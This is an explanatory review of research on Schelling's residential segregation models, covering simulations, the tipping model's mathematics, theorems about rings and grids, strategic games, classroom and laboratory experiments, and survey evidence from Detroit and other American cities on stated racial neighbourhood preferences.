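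Researchers disagree about whether board size affects segregation. Raimbault and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Singh and colleagues, in which some tolerance levels produced segregation on an 8 by 8 board but not on a 100 by 100 board. Boke and colleagues agree with an earlier finding that board size has no effect once it is separated from the number of neighbours. Schelling used a small board, so the answer affects how far his results generalise.

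Raimbault and colleagues ran Schelling's model on 45 patterns of housing density based on compact cities such as Vienna, cities with several centres such as Liège, and broken-up cities such as Augsburg. The dissimilarity index was about 0.1 higher in the last two types than in compact cities, because thinly populated land separated the groups. The estimated effect of the agents' demands was the same whether or not the analysis included the type of city, and they concluded that urban form adds to the sorting without interacting with those demands. But they ran every combination of demands on every type of city, so the design was balanced and the two estimates would agree even if form and demand did interact.

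### Satisfied movers and maximisers

Schelling's contented agents never move, although real people also change address for reasons such as a new job. On a nearly full board where each agent has 24 surrounding squares, if contented agents stay put, a random board remains mixed at demands up to 7 in 24 (29 per cent) and segregates from 9 in 24. If each contented agent instead tries to move one time in a hundred, the board segregates from 5 in 24 (21 per cent). Random moves probably create chance clusters, some of which then grow. But at 21 per cent the process takes about 10,000 rounds, or more than eight centuries if a round stands for a month, compared with four rounds at a demand of one-half.

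Without random moves, the outcome depends heavily on the starting pattern. A fully segregated board stays segregated at any level of demand for similar neighbors, even one so low that a mixed board would stay mixed. *The Third State of the Schelling Model of Residential Dynamics* argues that versions in which contented agents never move are irrelevant to real societies, because their results depend on assumptions that nobody can test. This criticism applies to Schelling's own rule, but his main finding holds, and even becomes stronger, when contented agents can also move.

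The same paper compares satisficers, which settle for a location that is good enough, with maximisers. A maximiser that always prefers more neighbours of its own kind ranks vacancies by their share of like neighbours. Subtracting its demand from every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the demand doesn't affect its choice, and the board segregates completely whatever the demand. Schelling's finding that a mild demand can leave a board mixed while a slightly stronger one segregates it therefore requires satisficers.

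### Mixed and segregated areas on one board

Agents of the same colour can have different demands. If half of each colour want at least one-eighth of their neighbours to be of their own colour and the other half want five-sixths, the demanding agents gather in solid blocks of each colour, and the tolerant agents of both colours share a mixed area between them. This happens whether the board starts random or fully segregated. The same pattern appears when one half demands about a fifth or less and the other half more than two-thirds. A similar pattern can also arise when everyone has the same low demand but one colour outnumbers the other. The majority then has a solid patch to itself, and the rest of the board is mixed.

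No agent on Epstein and Axtell's board, where demands varied, was tolerant enough to produce such a mixed area. The runs also bear on the question Epstein and Axtell left open about "color-blind" agents. If only 5 per cent of the agents are tolerant and the rest are very demanding, the board stays segregated and the tolerant ones live along the border between the groups. As their share rises, the mixed area grows almost in proportion, but the tolerant agents do not change where the others want to live.

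### Agents who prefer an even mix

In 2007 Romans Pancs and Nicolaas Vriend reported that a city can segregate even when its agents strictly prefer a perfectly even neighbourhood and play best responses, meaning that each chooses the best place available given where everyone else currently lives. *Phase diagram of a Schelling segregation model* notes a similar outcome, with some caveats, in versions whose agents do not always want more neighbours of their own kind.

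A single arrival or departure can upset an even mix. If agents who cannot have an even mix would rather be in the majority than in the minority, they leave places where the other colour outnumbers them. Each departure leaves the remaining agents of that colour in a smaller minority and makes them more likely to leave too. The agents follow their preferences at every step, but none considers how its move affects the neighbours it leaves or joins. Schelling's few boards with integration-minded agents instead produced elaborate mixed patterns, so the outcome depends not only on a taste for mixture but also on how agents rank their second-best choices and which moves they can make.

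Pancs and Vriend inferred that promoting openness and tolerance might not be enough to integrate a city. The runs with uneven demands suggest that the kind of tolerance matters. Agents who want an exact balance may leave a street when they become a slight minority there, but agents who accept almost any mix stay.

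## What can be derived by mathematics: tipping curves and theorems

A simulation gives results only for its own runs, while a theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cities far too large to simulate. Mathematicians have usually had to change Schelling's checkerboard model before they could prove anything about it. His tipping model needs no changes, because he designed it so that anyone can work out the results on a graph.

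### The tipping model

Schelling described a single area with a fixed boundary, such as a street, a church or a club, that everyone prefers to the alternatives. People care only about the ratio of blacks to whites inside it. Each person leaves when the ratio exceeds their limit and returns when it is acceptable again. Everyone knows the current ratio, but nobody tries to predict how it will change. Schelling also assumed that the least tolerant people leave first and the most tolerant enter first, so the whites inside are always the most tolerant whites.

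The simplest case has 100 whites whose limits fall in a straight line. The most tolerant accepts *a* blacks per white, the least tolerant accepts none, and the rest are spread evenly between them. If W whites are inside, the least tolerant of them accepts a(1 − W/100) blacks per white. Multiplying by W gives the number of blacks that all W whites will accept:

blacks accepted = aW(1 − W/100)

With a = 2, the median white accepts equal numbers of blacks and whites.

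| Whites inside | Limit of the least tolerant (blacks per white) | Blacks accepted by all |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.5 | 37.5 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 50 |
| 75 | 0.5 | 37.5 |

The number of blacks that a group of whites will accept forms an arch when plotted against the size of the group. A small group accepts few because it is small, and a large group accepts few because it includes intolerant members.

If 50 blacks with the same spread of tolerance are added, B of them will accept up to 2B(1 − B/50) whites. This curve peaks at 25 whites, when there are 25 blacks. Everyone in an area with 25 of each is therefore content, but the mix is unstable. A 26th white would accept 1.48 blacks per white and finds fewer than one, so that person moves in. The least tolerant black inside accepts one white per black, now faces 1.04, and leaves. The next accepts 1.04 but faces 1.08, and leaves too. Each departure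 raises the ratio of whites to blacks by more than the next person's extra tolerance, so all the blacks leave and the remaining whites move in.

Many other mixtures would also satisfy everyone present, but they all unravel in the same way, because a mixture that suits the residents attracts outsiders. The only stable outcomes are 100 whites with no blacks and 50 blacks with no whites. Which one occurs depends on the starting numbers and how quickly each group moves.

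### When a mixture lasts

Schelling found a lasting mixture by making people more tolerant and the groups equal in size. Suppose there are 100 blacks and 100 whites and a = 5, so that the median person accepts 2.5 people of the other colour for each of their own. Then 80 whites accept 5 × 80 × 0.2 = 80 blacks, and 80 blacks accept 80 whites. An 81st white would accept at most 0.95 blacks per white but would face a ratio of 0.99, so they stay out, and so does an 81st black for the same reason.

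We can calculate how tolerant people must be. With equal groups, the two curves cross where W = aW(1 − W/100), which gives W = 100(1 − 1/a). The slope of the whites' curve at that point is a(1 − 2W/100) = 2 − a.

Suppose one extra black person enters at the crossing. The whites' curve drops by a − 2 blacks for every additional white, so 1/(a − 2) whites must leave before the remaining ones are content. Another 1/(a − 2)² blacks are then willing to enter, and so on. With a = 5 the slope is −3, so a third of a white leaves, a ninth of a black enters, and the disturbance dies out. With a = 2.5 the slope is −0.5, so two whites leave, four blacks enter, and the mixture collapses. The mixture is therefore stable only if the slope is below −1. This means a must be greater than 3, so the median person must accept being outnumbered by more than three to two. The condition is the same however fast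 either group reacts.

Even at a = 5 the all-white and all-black areas remain stable. To turn an all-white area into the 80–80 mixture, about 28 blacks would have to arrive together, since a smaller group would find too many whites and leave.

### How greater tolerance can destroy a mixture

If a stays at 5 but the number of blacks is halved to 50, the most whites that any number of blacks will accept is 62.5. Whites are tolerant enough to keep entering past that point, and once 63 are inside, the blacks leave.

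Now suppose that the 60 least tolerant whites refuse to live with any blacks at all. Only 40 whites enter, 40 blacks accept them, and the mixture is stable. If those 60 whites became as tolerant as before, they would move in and the mixture would collapse. Schelling noted that a rule admitting only 40 whites would have the same effect as the intolerance of the other 60, because their absence protects the mixture. Making all the whites less tolerant would not protect it. He concluded that, in general, a mixture lasts only if the minority is the more tolerant group.

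Schelling pointed out that the curves fit equally well for people who prefer mixed areas, if the limit is the ratio at which being outnumbered outweighs that preference. He also warned against treating a typical limit as the tipping point. If most white residents accept a neighbourhood that is up to 20 per cent black, departures may start or speed up at a quite different percentage, because that percentage depends on the whole spread of limits and on how many people are waiting to enter.

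Schelling left out speculation, delays, organised action and mistaken beliefs about the ratio. He also gave little space to where people who leave go, although this affects which mixtures are stable. If they must all live in one other area, the 80–80 mixture disappears, while the case of 100 whites and 50 blacks gains a stable mixture.

Later researchers have made the model more formal. Dokumacı and Sandholm (2007), in *Schelling Redux*, dropped Schelling's restrictions on how people adjust. They showed that a simple system describing only the totals reveals the key properties of the full system, which tracks people of every tolerance. Kollmann, Marsiglio and colleagues (2021), in *Social Interactions, Residential Segregation and The Dynamics of Tipping*, derived conditions for integration and segregation that depend on how strongly the majority reacts to its neighbours, what it gains by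 leaving, and how likely the minority is to leave. *Neighborhoods and Individual Preferences A Markovian Model* (2024) uses a model where people move with probabilities that depend on the local mix, and gives the exact minimum strength of preference needed for stable segregation.

### Agents who sometimes make mistakes

The checkerboard is harder to analyse because it has no single long-run outcome to calculate. In *An Analysis of One-Dimensional Schelling Segregation*, Brandt, Immorlica and colleagues (2012) explain that the process may end in complete segregation, complete integration or many states in between. In 1998 the economist Peyton Young found a way round this. He put agents on a ring, each wanting at least one of its two neighbours to be of its own type, and let randomly chosen pairs trade places. Trades that make both agents content always go ahead. Harmful trades also happen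 occasionally, and the more harmful they are, the rarer they are. The process can therefore leave any arrangement, which makes it possible to calculate where it spends most of its time. As harmful trades become very rare, it spends most of its time in total segregation.

Zhang (2004), in *Residential segregation in an all-integrationist world*, proved a similar result in two dimensions for agents who all like an even mix best. The grid has no vacancies, so agents move by trading places in pairs. One can pay the other to agree, so a trade is likely whenever it raises their combined payoff. The proof requires only that an agent's payoff rise until half its neighbours share its colour and then fall more gently, so that it would rather live entirely among its own colour than be the only one of its colour among the other.

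Suppose each agent has eight neighbours. It gains 2 for each like neighbour up to four and loses 1 for each one beyond four. Its payoff is 8 when four neighbours are like it, 4 when all eight are and 0 when none are.

- **A segregating trade:** A white agent with two like neighbours and a black agent with three have payoffs of 4 and 6. If they trade places, the white agent has five like neighbours and the black agent six, and the payoffs are 7 and 6. The total rises by 3, while the number of unlike neighbouring pairs falls by 6.
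- **An integrating trade:** A white agent with seven like neighbours would gain 2 by moving to a place where it has five. The black agent living there would go from three like neighbours to one and lose 4. The white agent cannot pay enough to make up for that, so the trade is unlikely. It would have added 4 unlike pairs.

In both cases the change in the two traders' combined payoff is half the fall in the number of unlike pairs of neighbours. Zhang showed that the proportion is fixed for every trade between a black and a white agent. Every trade that raises the traders' combined payoff therefore reduces the number of unlike pairs, and can be reversed only by mistake. With payoffs at this scale and moderate noise, the segregating trade goes ahead about 95 per cent of the time and the integrating one about 12 per cent. If mistakes are rare, in the long run the grid is almost always in one of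 the arrangements with the fewest unlike pairs.

Raising the value that agents place on an even mix from 8 to 80 would leave the combined gain from each trade unchanged, because the proportion depends only on how much better an entirely like neighbourhood is than an entirely unlike one. The traders also ignore the effect on their neighbours, who may all be worse off after a trade that pleases the two movers.

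A companion paper, *A Dynamic Model of Residential Segregation* (Zhang, 2004), assumes that blacks do not care about colour, that whites slightly prefer white neighbours, and that housing costs more where fewer homes are vacant. Whites then bid up prices near other whites, and blacks, who earn the same as whites, have no reason to pay the premium. In the long run the two groups live apart, whites pay more for equivalent homes, and black areas have more vacancies. Segregation maximises total welfare in this model, whereas it makes agents worse off when they prefer an even mix.

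A model may also take too long to reach its long-run state for that state to matter. *Exponential Segregation in a Two-Dimensional Schelling Model with Tolerant Individuals* (Immorlica, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2015) cites an observation by Möbius and Rosenblat that Young's and Zhang's processes quickly reach moderately segregated patterns, then stay in them for an exponentially long time before total segregation appears. It also reports a result by Bhakta, Miracle and Randall that a related process moves slowly towards full segregation when noise is low and quickly to an integrated pattern when noise is high.

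### Segregation on a ring without mistakes

Brandt and colleagues gave the first rigorous analysis of a Schelling model whose agents never make harmful moves. The agents live on a ring, and each agent's neighbourhood consists of itself and the *w* nearest agents on each side. Each agent wants at least half of its neighbourhood to be its own colour. At each step, two dissatisfied agents of opposite colours trade places.

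On a large ring, the process almost certainly stops, and the average single-colour block is then no longer than a constant times w², whatever the size of the ring. Later work, which Immorlica and colleagues cite, reduced the bound to a constant times w. In a run that Hayes (2013) reported in *American Scientist*, 120 agents with w = 4 went from 60 blocks to 8, an average of 15 agents each. Schelling's 70 people, who had the same number of neighbours, ended up in blocks averaging about 12. A ring of a million agents with w = 4 would end up with tens of thousands of short blocks and would look mixed from a distance.

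The blocks stop growing because they run into firewalls, which are rows of w + 1 agents of the same colour. Each agent in a firewall has the other w as neighbours, which is enough to satisfy it whatever happens outside, so it never moves. The proof therefore depends on how far apart firewalls form.

Some stretches of the ring start with a surplus of one colour by chance. Minority agents inside the stretch are discontented and leave, which increases the surplus, but majority agents just outside may be leaving too, which reduces it. The stretch becomes a firewall if the surplus survives all the departures. Brandt and colleagues compared this to counting votes in random order. If the winner has p votes and the loser q, the winner leads throughout the count with probability (p − q)/(p + q). Here there are about w votes and the lead is about √w, so the probability is about 1/√w at one end of the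 stretch and 1/w for both ends. Roughly one in w stretches therefore becomes a firewall, and each stretch is a few times w long, which gives the w² in the theorem.

In *Digital morphogenesis via Schelling segregation* (2013), Barmpalias, Elwes and Lewis-Pye worked out what happens at other demands when w is large and the ring is much larger than w.

| Demand | Final pattern |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.353 | Almost nobody moves, and the ring stays mixed |
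| Between 0.353 and one-half | Blocks whose length grows exponentially with w |
| One-half | Blocks no longer than a multiple of w² |
| Above one-half | One block of each colour |

Between 0.353 and one-half, agents who demand more end up in shorter blocks, so less tolerance produces less segregation. This happens because a lower demand leaves fewer agents discontented at the start. With w = 60, about 46 per cent of agents on a random ring are discontented at a demand of one-half, about one in 400 at 0.38 and about three in a million at 0.3. At one-half, firewalls form everywhere at once and soon block one another. At 0.38, the few places where movement starts are far apart, so a block can grow for a long distance before it meets one of the other colour.

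At a demand of 0.3, another obstacle stops the growth. Some stretches contain enough agents of one colour to keep those agents content whatever surrounds them. At low demands these stretches are much more common than discontented agents, so any movement soon reaches one and stops there. The two are about equally rare at a demand of 0.353.

### Two dimensions

Immorlica and colleagues extended the result for demands just below one-half to a grid. They replaced trading with a simpler rule under which a discontented agent changes colour, as if it had left the city and someone of the other colour had taken its home. A neighbourhood in their model is a square extending w cells in each direction from the agent. If the demand is (1 − ε)/2, with ε small, the expected radius of the single-colour region around an agent is at least e^(cε²w²) for some positive constant c, so doubling w quadruples the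 exponent.

Most discontented agents on the grid set off only a few changes nearby. A few, which Immorlica and colleagues call viral, have slightly more of the other colour around them. A viral agent's surroundings are likely to turn entirely to that colour, which makes the neighbours just beyond discontented too. The region spreads until it meets a strong concentration of the opposite colour, usually very far away. The proof that it covers a given agent before a rival region does compares the two regions with infections spreading across a grid at known speeds.

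The theorem requires an enormous grid. The starting points could be so rare that a finite city has none, and the city would then stay mixed at a demand for which the theorem predicts vast single-colour regions.

*Improved Intolerance Intervals and Size Bounds for a Schelling-Type Spin System* (Omidvar and Franceschetti, 2018) widened the range of demands known to produce exponentially large regions from about 0.488–0.512 to about 0.433–0.567, excluding exactly one-half. *Self-organized Segregation on the Grid* (2017) covers demands from 0.344 to 0.656 if the regions need only be almost entirely one colour. None of these ranges includes one-third or one-half, the two demands that readers associate with Schelling.

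His own neighbourhoods were also too small for such precise thresholds. With at most eight neighbours, an agent's share of like neighbours must be a fraction with a denominator of eight or less. There are only 23 such fractions from 0 to 1, and none lies between 0.34 and 0.37. Two runs with demands of 0.34 and 0.37 and the same random draws therefore have the same discontented agents at the first step, make the same moves and arrive at the same board. The same is true at every later step. *Absence of critical scaling in the Schelling segregation model* (2026) proves this, and it means that a graph of segregation against demand on such a board is a step function. An estimate that segregation begins at "35 per cent" can mean only that it begins somewhere between one-third and three-eighths.

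When demands are very high, results for the ring are a poor guide to the checkerboard. In Hayes's checkerboard simulation, discontented agents jump to random vacancies. Above a demand of about 0.75, they kept moving while the colours stayed mixed, which he called "integration that everyone hates". He did not know whether the colours would eventually separate on a larger board. On the ring, where agents may trade places whenever neither ends up with fewer like neighbours, complete segregation is almost certain.

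None of these theorems covers the rule Schelling used with coins, in which agents move to the nearest acceptable vacancy. The proofs about the size of single-colour blocks and regions are for models in which agents trade places or change colour and every square is full. Hayes found that moving to the nearest place instead of a random one seems to change the results dramatically in some cases, so the same thresholds may not apply.

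### Selfish and cooperative movers

Zhang's proof depended on one shape of payoff function. Grauwin, Bertin and colleagues (2009), in *Competition between collective and individual dynamics*, solved a model for any payoff function by dividing the city into blocks whose residents all share one neighbourhood. In the basic version, all agents have the same colour and care only about how full their block is. Utility rises steadily from 0 in an empty block to 1 in a half-full one, then falls to a value m, between 0 and 1, in a full one. If half the flats in the city are occupied, every agent could have a utility of 1.

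Selfish agents do not keep every block half full. Suppose m = 0.5 and each block has 100 flats and 50 residents, so every agent has utility 1. Some influence outside the model, such as a friend across town, leads one agent to move to another block. Its own utility drops to 0.99. The 49 people it leaves drop to 0.98 and the 50 it joins drop to 0.99, a combined loss of 1.48 that the mover ignores. Each of the 49 can now gain 0.01 by moving to a third block that still has 50 residents. Every departure makes leaving more attractive for those who remain, and the block empties. In a city of 36 such blocks, the agents ended up in 20 blocks with about 90 residents each, leaving 16 empty. By the formula, their utility was then about 0.6 instead of 1.

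To find the long-run state of a city of selfish agents, Grauwin and colleagues imagine filling each block one agent at a time and add up the utility each newcomer gets on arrival. The city settles where this sum, taken over all blocks, is highest. Newcomers get 0.5 on average in a block that fills to 50 agents, because the early ones arrive when it is nearly empty, and 0.63 in a block that fills to 90. Selfish moves therefore favour crowded blocks, although their residents would be happier in half-full ones.

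Grauwin and colleagues then let each agent take account of a fraction α of its move's effect on everyone else. The mixed city becomes the long-run state when α exceeds 1/(3 − 2m), which is one-half for m = 0.5 and one-third for m = 0. One can think of α as a tax on the harm a mover does. The standard economic argument is that the tax should equal the full harm, but here part of it is enough. A small tax may still achieve nothing. With m = 0.8, average utility does not improve until α reaches 0.2, and the mixed city requires about 0.71.

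The same contrast appeared with two colours, and also when Grauwin and colleagues replaced the blocks with each agent's 108 nearest squares. They simulated the second case because the exact solution applies only to blocks.

### Schelling games

Computer scientists have since treated the checkerboard as a game in which agents choose where to live by maximising a payoff. In a jump game an agent may move to a vacant place, and in a swap game two agents may trade places. An arrangement is an equilibrium if no such move would benefit every agent making it. The price of anarchy is the best possible total payoff divided by the total in the worst equilibrium, so a value of 1 means that selfish choices do not lower the total in any equilibrium. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead.

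Suppose four red and four blue agents live on a ring, and each agent's payoff is the share of its two neighbours that are its own colour. Two blocks of four give the maximum total payoff, 6. Four blocks of two give a total of 4, because each agent has one like neighbour. No two agents can both gain by swapping places in this second arrangement, so it is an equilibrium. No equilibrium on this ring has a lower total, so the price of anarchy (the best total divided by the worst equilibrium total) is 6/4, or 1.5.

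These agents prefer segregation, so the mixed ring is inefficient. If a red pair and the blue pair next to it traded places together, the ring would be fully segregated, with one member of each pair better off and nobody worse off. Carniglia and Escobar (2020) proved that in their model of a city, the only equilibria that small groups cannot upset are completely segregated ones. Moving together can therefore strengthen segregation, as well as restore a mixture as Schelling remarked.

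*Schelling Segregation with Strategic Agents* identifies Zhang's model as the only closely related earlier game, but notes that Zhang's agents pay one another and that a random trade can leave one or both worse off, which the newer games do not allow. Most papers on such games assume that agents want neighbours of their own type, and study whether an equilibrium exists, how hard it is to compute and how good it is.

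*Variety-Seeking Jump Games on Graphs* (2025) studies agents who want many types around them. In earlier games with diversity-minded agents, the price of anarchy often approached 1 as the number of agents or types grew. For variety-seekers, most of the new bounds grow in proportion to one of those numbers, so selfish choices can fall further short of the best outcome in a larger or more diverse society. *Cities at Play* (2026) looks for ways to improve equilibria in bounded neighbourhoods like those of the tipping model. It draws on congestion games, in which a resource such as a road becomes less useful as more people choose it.

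Strategic agents are more rational than Schelling's in one respect, since they pick the best available move instead of the first acceptable one. But an equilibrium requires only that no agent can gain from its next move, so the agents need not look further ahead. Most of these models leave out agents that would accept a worse place now to get a better one later.

### Sugarscape as a Markov chain

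Sugarscape has too many interacting parts for theorems of this kind, but it is still possible to prove results about its long-run behaviour. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009) argue in *Techniques to Understand Computer Simulations* that many social simulations are Markov chains, processes in which the next state depends only on the present state and chance, so established theorems about such chains apply to them. Their supplement, *Epstein and Axtell's Sugarscape*, analyses the book's one-resource model in this way.

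In the wealth run, the state consists of the sugar on each square and each agent's position, wealth, vision, metabolism, age and maximum age. The number of possible states is finite, because no agent can live more than 100 steps or own more than about 325 units of sugar, but there are more than 10^350 ways just to place 250 agents on 2,500 squares.

One can nevertheless prove that the starting conditions do not affect the long run. For more than 100 steps, every newcomer could happen to have a vision of 1, a metabolism of 4 and 5 units of sugar, and land in the desert. Each would starve within two steps and be replaced by another, while all the original agents died of hunger or old age and the sugar grew back everywhere. This is extremely unlikely, but it is possible from any state and always leads to the same board, with full hills and 250 newcomers in the desert. A finite Markov chain has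 a single long-run distribution if it can reach some state from every other state and its returns to that state have no fixed period. The average Gini coefficient over a very long run must therefore be the same whether the agents begin equal or one of them begins rich. The theorem does not give this value, so researchers still have to estimate it by simulation.

The same reasoning shows that a population will eventually die out if its agents die and have children instead of being replaced, and each child's sex is random. There is always a tiny chance that every child will be a daughter until the last male has died. Because the grid can hold only 2,500 agents, this chance never falls below some fixed positive number, so with unlimited time such a run of daughters will happen. The populations that Epstein and Axtell described as lasting and the ones that collapsed in Kehoe's program differ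 in how long they survive, which so far only simulation has been able to measure.

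## Experiments and surveys with people

Schelling's rule assumes that people have a fixed demand for like neighbours and that they move to the nearest acceptable place without considering what others will do next. Surveys test the first assumption by asking people which neighbourhoods they would accept. Laboratory experiments test the second by paying people for having like neighbours, which sets their demand, and then watching how they move.

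### Eight people in a ring

Benito, Brañas-Garza and colleagues put 96 Spanish students into rings of eight for *Sequential vs. Simultaneous Schelling Models* (working paper 2009, journal article 2011). Red and white scarves alternated around each ring, so at the start nobody had a neighbour with the same colour scarf. Students who had at least one such neighbour at the end earned 2 euros, and the others earned nothing. In four rings the students decided in turn, and in the other eight they all decided at once.

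In the rings where people took turns, Schelling's rule predicts that the first, fourth and seventh people move and that the colours then separate completely. This happened in three of the four rings. In the other, the first person was discontented but stayed put, and the second, fifth and eighth moved instead. The colours still separated completely, and the first person collected 2 euros without moving.

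Moving is riskier when everyone moves at once, because the neighbour someone chooses may also leave. Yet six or seven of the eight rings (the working paper gives both counts) separated completely within two rounds. After the first round, most people who were still discontented joined a pair that had already formed, since its members had no reason to leave. Benito and colleagues call these pairs focal points, Schelling's term for hints that let people coordinate without talking.

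The team then repeated the simultaneous version with 64 people and charged half a euro per move. Only 24 people moved in the first round, compared with 48 when moving was free, but seven of the eight rings still separated completely.

The design favours this result. With four people of each colour, there are only 12 ways to fill the ring so that everyone has a like neighbour. In eight of them the colours are completely separate, and in the other four they alternate in pairs, so a ring that reached one of the 12 at random would be fully segregated two times out of three. The experiment shows that people move until they get what the experimenter pays for, but it is weak evidence on whether mild demands lead to strong segregation, because a ring of eight allows almost no intermediate patterns.

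### Waiting for somebody else to move

The student who stayed put had noticed that one move can make four people content, which Schelling's agents never notice. If the fourth person steps between the fifth and the sixth, the mover gains a like neighbour in the sixth, and the third and fifth, no longer separated by the mover, become like neighbours too. Two moves can therefore be enough to make the whole ring content.

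*Strategic Behavior in Schelling Dynamics* (Benito, Brañas-Garza and colleagues, 2011) works out what fully rational people would do if moving had any cost. The eighth person decides last and cannot wait for someone else to move, so that person moves if still discontented, which brings the seventh and the first together. The first person can foresee this and stay put. If everyone reasons backwards in this way, only the fourth and the eighth move, and the ring ends in alternating pairs.

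They tested this on 136 people in 17 rings. Two members of each ring, drawn by lot, could win 50 euros for having a like neighbour at the end of a randomly chosen round. Depending on the version, moving cost nothing, 5 euros or 20 euros. The experimenters laid the 5-euro or 20-euro note at each person's feet, and anyone who moved had to leave it behind.

In 374 decisions, Schelling's rule would have had the person move although waiting was the better choice. People waited in 13 per cent of these cases when moving was free, 34 per cent when it cost 5 euros and 44 per cent when it cost 20. Foresight also changed the result:

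| People in the ring who waited when they should | Rounds | Rounds ending in complete segregation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 67% |
| One | 48 | 44% |
| Two | 25 | 24% |
| Three or more | 11 | 0% |

Only 68 of the 145 rounds ended in complete segregation. Another 36 ended in alternating pairs, and in the remaining 41 somebody had no like neighbour. Those failures were more common when some people waited and others made clear mistakes, such as staying put when nobody was left to help them. In the published version of this work, *Strategic behaviour in Schelling dynamics*, Benito-Ostolaza, Branas-Garza and colleagues (2015) report that a high moving cost made complete segregation notably rarer and that a low one had no effect.

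Moving house is expensive, so these results suggest that real movers may have more reason to look ahead than Schelling allowed. But participants in the ring knew who was still to decide and in what order, which a householder wondering whether the neighbours will sell does not know.

### Swedish classes on a grid

Players showed much less foresight in a faster game. In *An Experimental Study of Segregation Mechanisms*, Tsvetkova, Nilsson and colleagues (2015) had 399 pupils in 20 Swedish school classes steer coloured figures around a six-by-six grid projected at the front of the room. Pupils could move up, down, left or right to the next empty square at any time. Each game lasted up to two minutes, and only the score at the end counted. Pupils could not win money, but they knew that everybody's total would appear on the screen.

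The classes played four games with different scoring rules, and the researchers compared the outcomes with those of simulated agents that always took the best square within reach.

| Game | What earned points | Simulated agents | Pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Enough like neighbours, as in Schelling's model | Segregated | Slightly more segregated |
| Diverse | A mixed neighbourhood | Mixed | Mixed |
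| Same and Diverse | Like neighbours up to a point, then fewer points for more | Segregated | Mostly well mixed |
| Same or Different | Neighbours all alike or all unlike | Higher scores | More segregated, lower scores |

In Schelling's own game, the pupils separated by colour into different sides or corners in 17 of 20 classes, usually within 30 seconds, as he would have expected. The surprising result came from the third game, whose scoring resembles the preferences with which Pancs and Vriend had produced segregated cities. In the simulation, a few agents quickly formed a border with an ideal mix on both sides. The rest stayed behind it among their own colour, where they scored poorly but could find nothing better. Pupils in that position kept moving and broke up the border.

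Pupils would not settle for a middling score, as satisficers would, but when they moved, they seemed to choose the direction at random, which maximisers would not do. Tsvetkova and colleagues gave their simulated agents the same two habits, and the new simulation matched the classes better, especially in the third and fourth games. Since they derived the habits from these classes, the better match is not independent confirmation.

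The pupils did respond to the incentives. In the Same game, someone with no like neighbours typically moved within two seconds, while someone with five or more stayed for over 20. But a class made 3.8 moves per second on average, too many for anyone to compare squares carefully, and moving was free. In the Spanish rings, a moving cost of just half a euro halved the number of people who moved in the first round. Such frequent moving fits situations where moving is very easy, and in their published version Tsvetkova and colleagues name guests mingling at a party, people choosing desks in a shared office, and online communities.

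### Can players prevent segregation?

Schelling noted that a group could restore a mixture by moving together. Players try to do this under his rules in a board game designed by Nicolás Olivé, Prignano and colleagues (2025) and described in *Using Gamified Experiments to Tame Complexity*. Red and blue tokens cover 80 per cent of a 20 by 20 board. Each team of four may move any discontented token, but only to a place where at least half its neighbours are its own colour. The team that makes every token content with the least segregation wins.

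Four teams finished, all with less segregation than typical simulated runs from the same starting boards. Those runs, 10,000 for each board, had average segregation scores between 0.86 and 0.89. Three of the teams also took more moves than the simulated average. Their results show that less segregated outcomes are possible under Schelling's rule if someone chooses the moves with the whole board in mind. But the players were mostly researchers at a workshop on social simulation, who knew the model and shared a goal, so the results aren't evidence of what ordinary movers would do.

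In *Neighborhood Sorting Through Parcel Acquisitions With Negative Externalities*, Frye, Isaac and Kitchens (2022) ran an experiment on a neighbourhood where each sale makes the next more likely, as in the tipping model, but people have to agree on a price. Eight participants each started with a plot. Two other participants could buy one plot each, and an outside buyer could buy all eight. Each plot the outside buyer acquired lowered the value of the others' plots, by 15 units after the second purchase, 30 after the third and 110 after the seventh.

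In one version, the outside buyer should at first get two plots. The resulting loss of 15 units cuts another owner's value from 130 to 115, below the 120 that the buyer can pay, so that owner sells. The loss then rises to 30, the next owner sells, and the chain continues until the buyer has every plot. But in the eight sessions that Frye and colleagues analysed, the buyer got only 3.6 plots on average. In two other versions, where theory predicted two and three plots, the buyer got 3.7 and 3.1.

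The owners' values therefore made almost no difference, although they should have decided the outcome. There were only eight sessions, and Frye and colleagues stress that they did not design a formal test of tipping. Still, the result points to the need to negotiate sales, which Schelling's curves omit. In his model, people leave as soon as the mix passes their limit. In the experiment, a buyer and a seller had to agree on each sale within 12 minutes, without knowing what the plot was worth to the other, so any failed sale could break the chain of departures.

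### What people say they want

In all these experiments the researchers chose the preferences. To find out what preferences people hold, Reynolds Farley and colleagues, in *Chocolate City, Vanilla Suburbs* (1978), showed residents of the Detroit area cards with drawings of 15 houses. The respondent's own house was in the middle, and the other 14 were coloured to show black or white occupants. White respondents in the 1976 survey answered as follows:

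| Black households among the 14 neighbours | Would feel uncomfortable | Would try to move out | Would not move in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 7% | 27% |
| 3 | 42% | 24% | 50% |
| 5 | 57% | 41% | 73% |
| 8 | 72% | 64% | 84% |

About 63 per cent of black respondents put the half-and-half neighbourhood first, and very few chose one that was entirely white or entirely black. Most white respondents said they would leave a half-and-half neighbourhood.

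In Schelling's model, with two equally large groups and evenly spread tolerance, a mixture can last only if the median person accepts being outnumbered by more than three to two. Nearly two-thirds of white respondents would have tried to leave the neighbourhood on the card with eight black households and seven white ones. Their median limit was therefore too low for a stable mixture even if every black resident had been perfectly tolerant of whites, since tolerance on one side does not stop the other side from leaving.

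In his tipping model, Schelling gave each person a single limit for both leaving and entering a neighbourhood. In Detroit, however, twice as many white respondents would have refused to move into a neighbourhood with three black households as would have left it. A street's composition can therefore change without any white flight, because white households that leave for ordinary reasons are not replaced by other white households.

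William Clark's *Residential Preferences and Neighborhood Racial Segregation* (1991) compared Schelling's curves with preferences stated in surveys from several American cities. Black respondents tended to prefer neighbourhoods that were about half black, and white respondents ones that were at least 80 per cent white. The curves Clark drew from the answers lacked the neat shape of Schelling's, but they led to the same conclusion, that a stable mixture was unlikely.

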